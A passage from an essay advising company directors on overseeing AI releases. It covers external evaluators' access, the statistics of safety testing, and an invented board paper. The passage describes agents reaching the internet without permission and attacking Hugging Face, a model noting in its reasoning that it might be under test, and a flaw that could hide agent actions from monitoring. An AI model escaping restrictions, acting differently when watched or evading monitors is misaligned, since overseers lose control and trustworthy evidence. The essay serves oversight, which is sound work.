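| Apollo | OpenAI chose it; payment unclear | OpenAI, and the public after redaction | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Agreement with OpenAI |
| METR | OpenAI chose it; METR takes no payment | OpenAI, and the public after redaction | Records and versions of the model from one training run | Agreement with OpenAI, but METR sets priorities within the run |
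| Transluce | OpenAI chose it; payment unclear | OpenAI, and the public except for results on internal-only models | Selected models, tests and safety documents; approved staff | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI chose it; payment unclear | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | The inner workings of models in training | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Accenture | Anthropic chose it and pays | Not yet settled | Access comparable to an employee's | Not yet settled |

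Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on payment from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the American institute with finding two security weaknesses in one of the company's agents. But the institutes work under voluntary agreements, so a company could decline to give them its next model.

AI companies could also share an inspection body. Tech Policy Press published a plan to fund independent AI assessments, modeled on the association that German businessmen formed to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first TÜV. A common fund would address the incentive that corrupted auditors in Gujarat, but only while it stayed in place. TÜV SÜD comes from the same tradition, yet at Brumadinho it was working for the company it inspected.

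### An invented release decision

Suppose an AI company has built an agent that writes software and runs it on customers' computers. The company expects customers to give the agent 100,000 tasks a day. It defines a serious failure as a damaging action that nobody authorised, such as breaking into another company's network. Three days before the planned launch, management sends the directors one line: "Safety testing complete, 300 runs, no serious failures, release recommended."

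By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, customers would experience 1,000 serious failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A model that failed once in 10,000 tasks would have a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300 runs (0.9999^300), but would still cause about ten serious failures a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

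Even the 1 per cent figure assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The testers may have run 30 situations ten times each. If the model behaves the same way every time in a given situation, they have only 30 separate observations, and the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent. They may also have tested the model with weaker tools than customers will have. OpenAI warns that a standard test setup can understate what a model can do.

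The directors postpone the vote and ask for a fuller paper. It might contain the following:

| Part of the paper | What the directors read |
|---|---|
| Hazards considered | Staff tested for break-ins, data theft and help with biological weapons. They did not test groups of agents working together. |
| State of each safeguard | Monitoring software caught 90 of 100 violations that staff had planted. It covers every customer but only 70 per cent of internal use. |
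| Near misses | Agents reached the internet without permission three times in two months. Each time, staff closed the route and resumed testing within a day. |
| Staff dissent | Two of the nine safety researchers oppose release until someone has tested groups of agents. Their own explanation and management's reply are attached. |
| The assessor's own text | In 200 of the 300 runs, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be taking a test. |
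| What the assessor could not see | She had six working days, saw no records of internal use and spoke only to approved staff. |
| Conditions for stopping | One confirmed break-in, or an hour without monitoring, halts the service. The head of security can stop it without asking, and only the board can approve a restart. |

The assessor's finding could raise the upper bound from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If the model behaved well in those 200 runs only because it recognised a test, just 100 runs are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. In the near misses, staff treated each escape as a separate fault and resumed testing quickly, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. Directors should ask who approved each restart and whether that person knew about the earlier escapes.

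The dissenting researchers have identified a gap that more tests of the same kind would not fill. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown how the agents that attacked Hugging Face would work together.

Instead of approving or rejecting a full release, the directors could order tests of groups of agents, require staff to extend the monitoring, and then approve a trial with customers who generate 1,000 tasks a day. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, about 30 serious failures would occur on the first day, and the stopping rule would end the trial. If the monitoring software detected no failures in 30 days, and it does catch nine in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to about 1 in 9,000 (3 divided by 27,000).

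A trial like this is acceptable only when the company can tolerate and repair a few failures. It would be reckless if a single failure could help someone make a biological weapon. Before any outsider uses the model, the directors need good evidence that it can't provide such help or that its safeguards hold against a determined attacker.

Directors need to see the board paper's sections on safeguards, near misses and stopping the work long before launch, because they are just as relevant when staff first give a model access to the company's own systems or begin testing its hacking ability. Part-time directors can't approve every such step, but they can set the conditions in advance, decide who may stop the work, and require immediate notice when AI agents get past a restriction.

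### The case against asking for more

Twenty business days with an assessor is about a quarter of the usual time between major releases, and managers could object to the delay because a less careful competitor may launch in the meantime. But much of the delay comes from bringing assessors in late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Directors could order managers to involve assessors during training, when there is still time to act on what they find. They could also require the full paper only for models with new dangerous abilities, and accept a shorter one for minor updates.

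Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. A description of a weak safeguard could also help an attacker. These concerns are serious, but the METR and Redwood trial suggests that companies can manage them. The two researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building, and still found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. A board paper can state that such a flaw exists, and whether anyone outside the company has checked the repair, without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

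A harder objection is that most directors could not judge the fuller paper. A former banker may not know whether catching 90 of 100 planted violations is good. But he can see that nobody tested groups of agents, and he can ask to meet the assessor without managers present. A director with technical expertise could help with the rest.

More documents can also make directors less attentive. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", in which boards receive too many uncoordinated reports, and suggests that internal auditors coordinate them. Assessors can have too much to read as well. Mother Jones reports that the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing important details. Directors should therefore ask which findings a person has checked.

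The most serious danger is that a clean report can give false comfort. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Mallen likewise told NPR that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings researchers tested.

For this reason, directors should not treat the assessor's report as a certificate, but they still need the report. They learn more from one confirmed break-in during testing than from hundreds of clean runs, so the assessor is most useful when she is looking for reasons to stop the release. Her refusal to reach a conclusion can also be informative. Apollo Research lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 among the models it has examined, but records that it declined to provide any formal assessment. If a summary listed only completed assessments, directors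 would not know to ask Apollo why.
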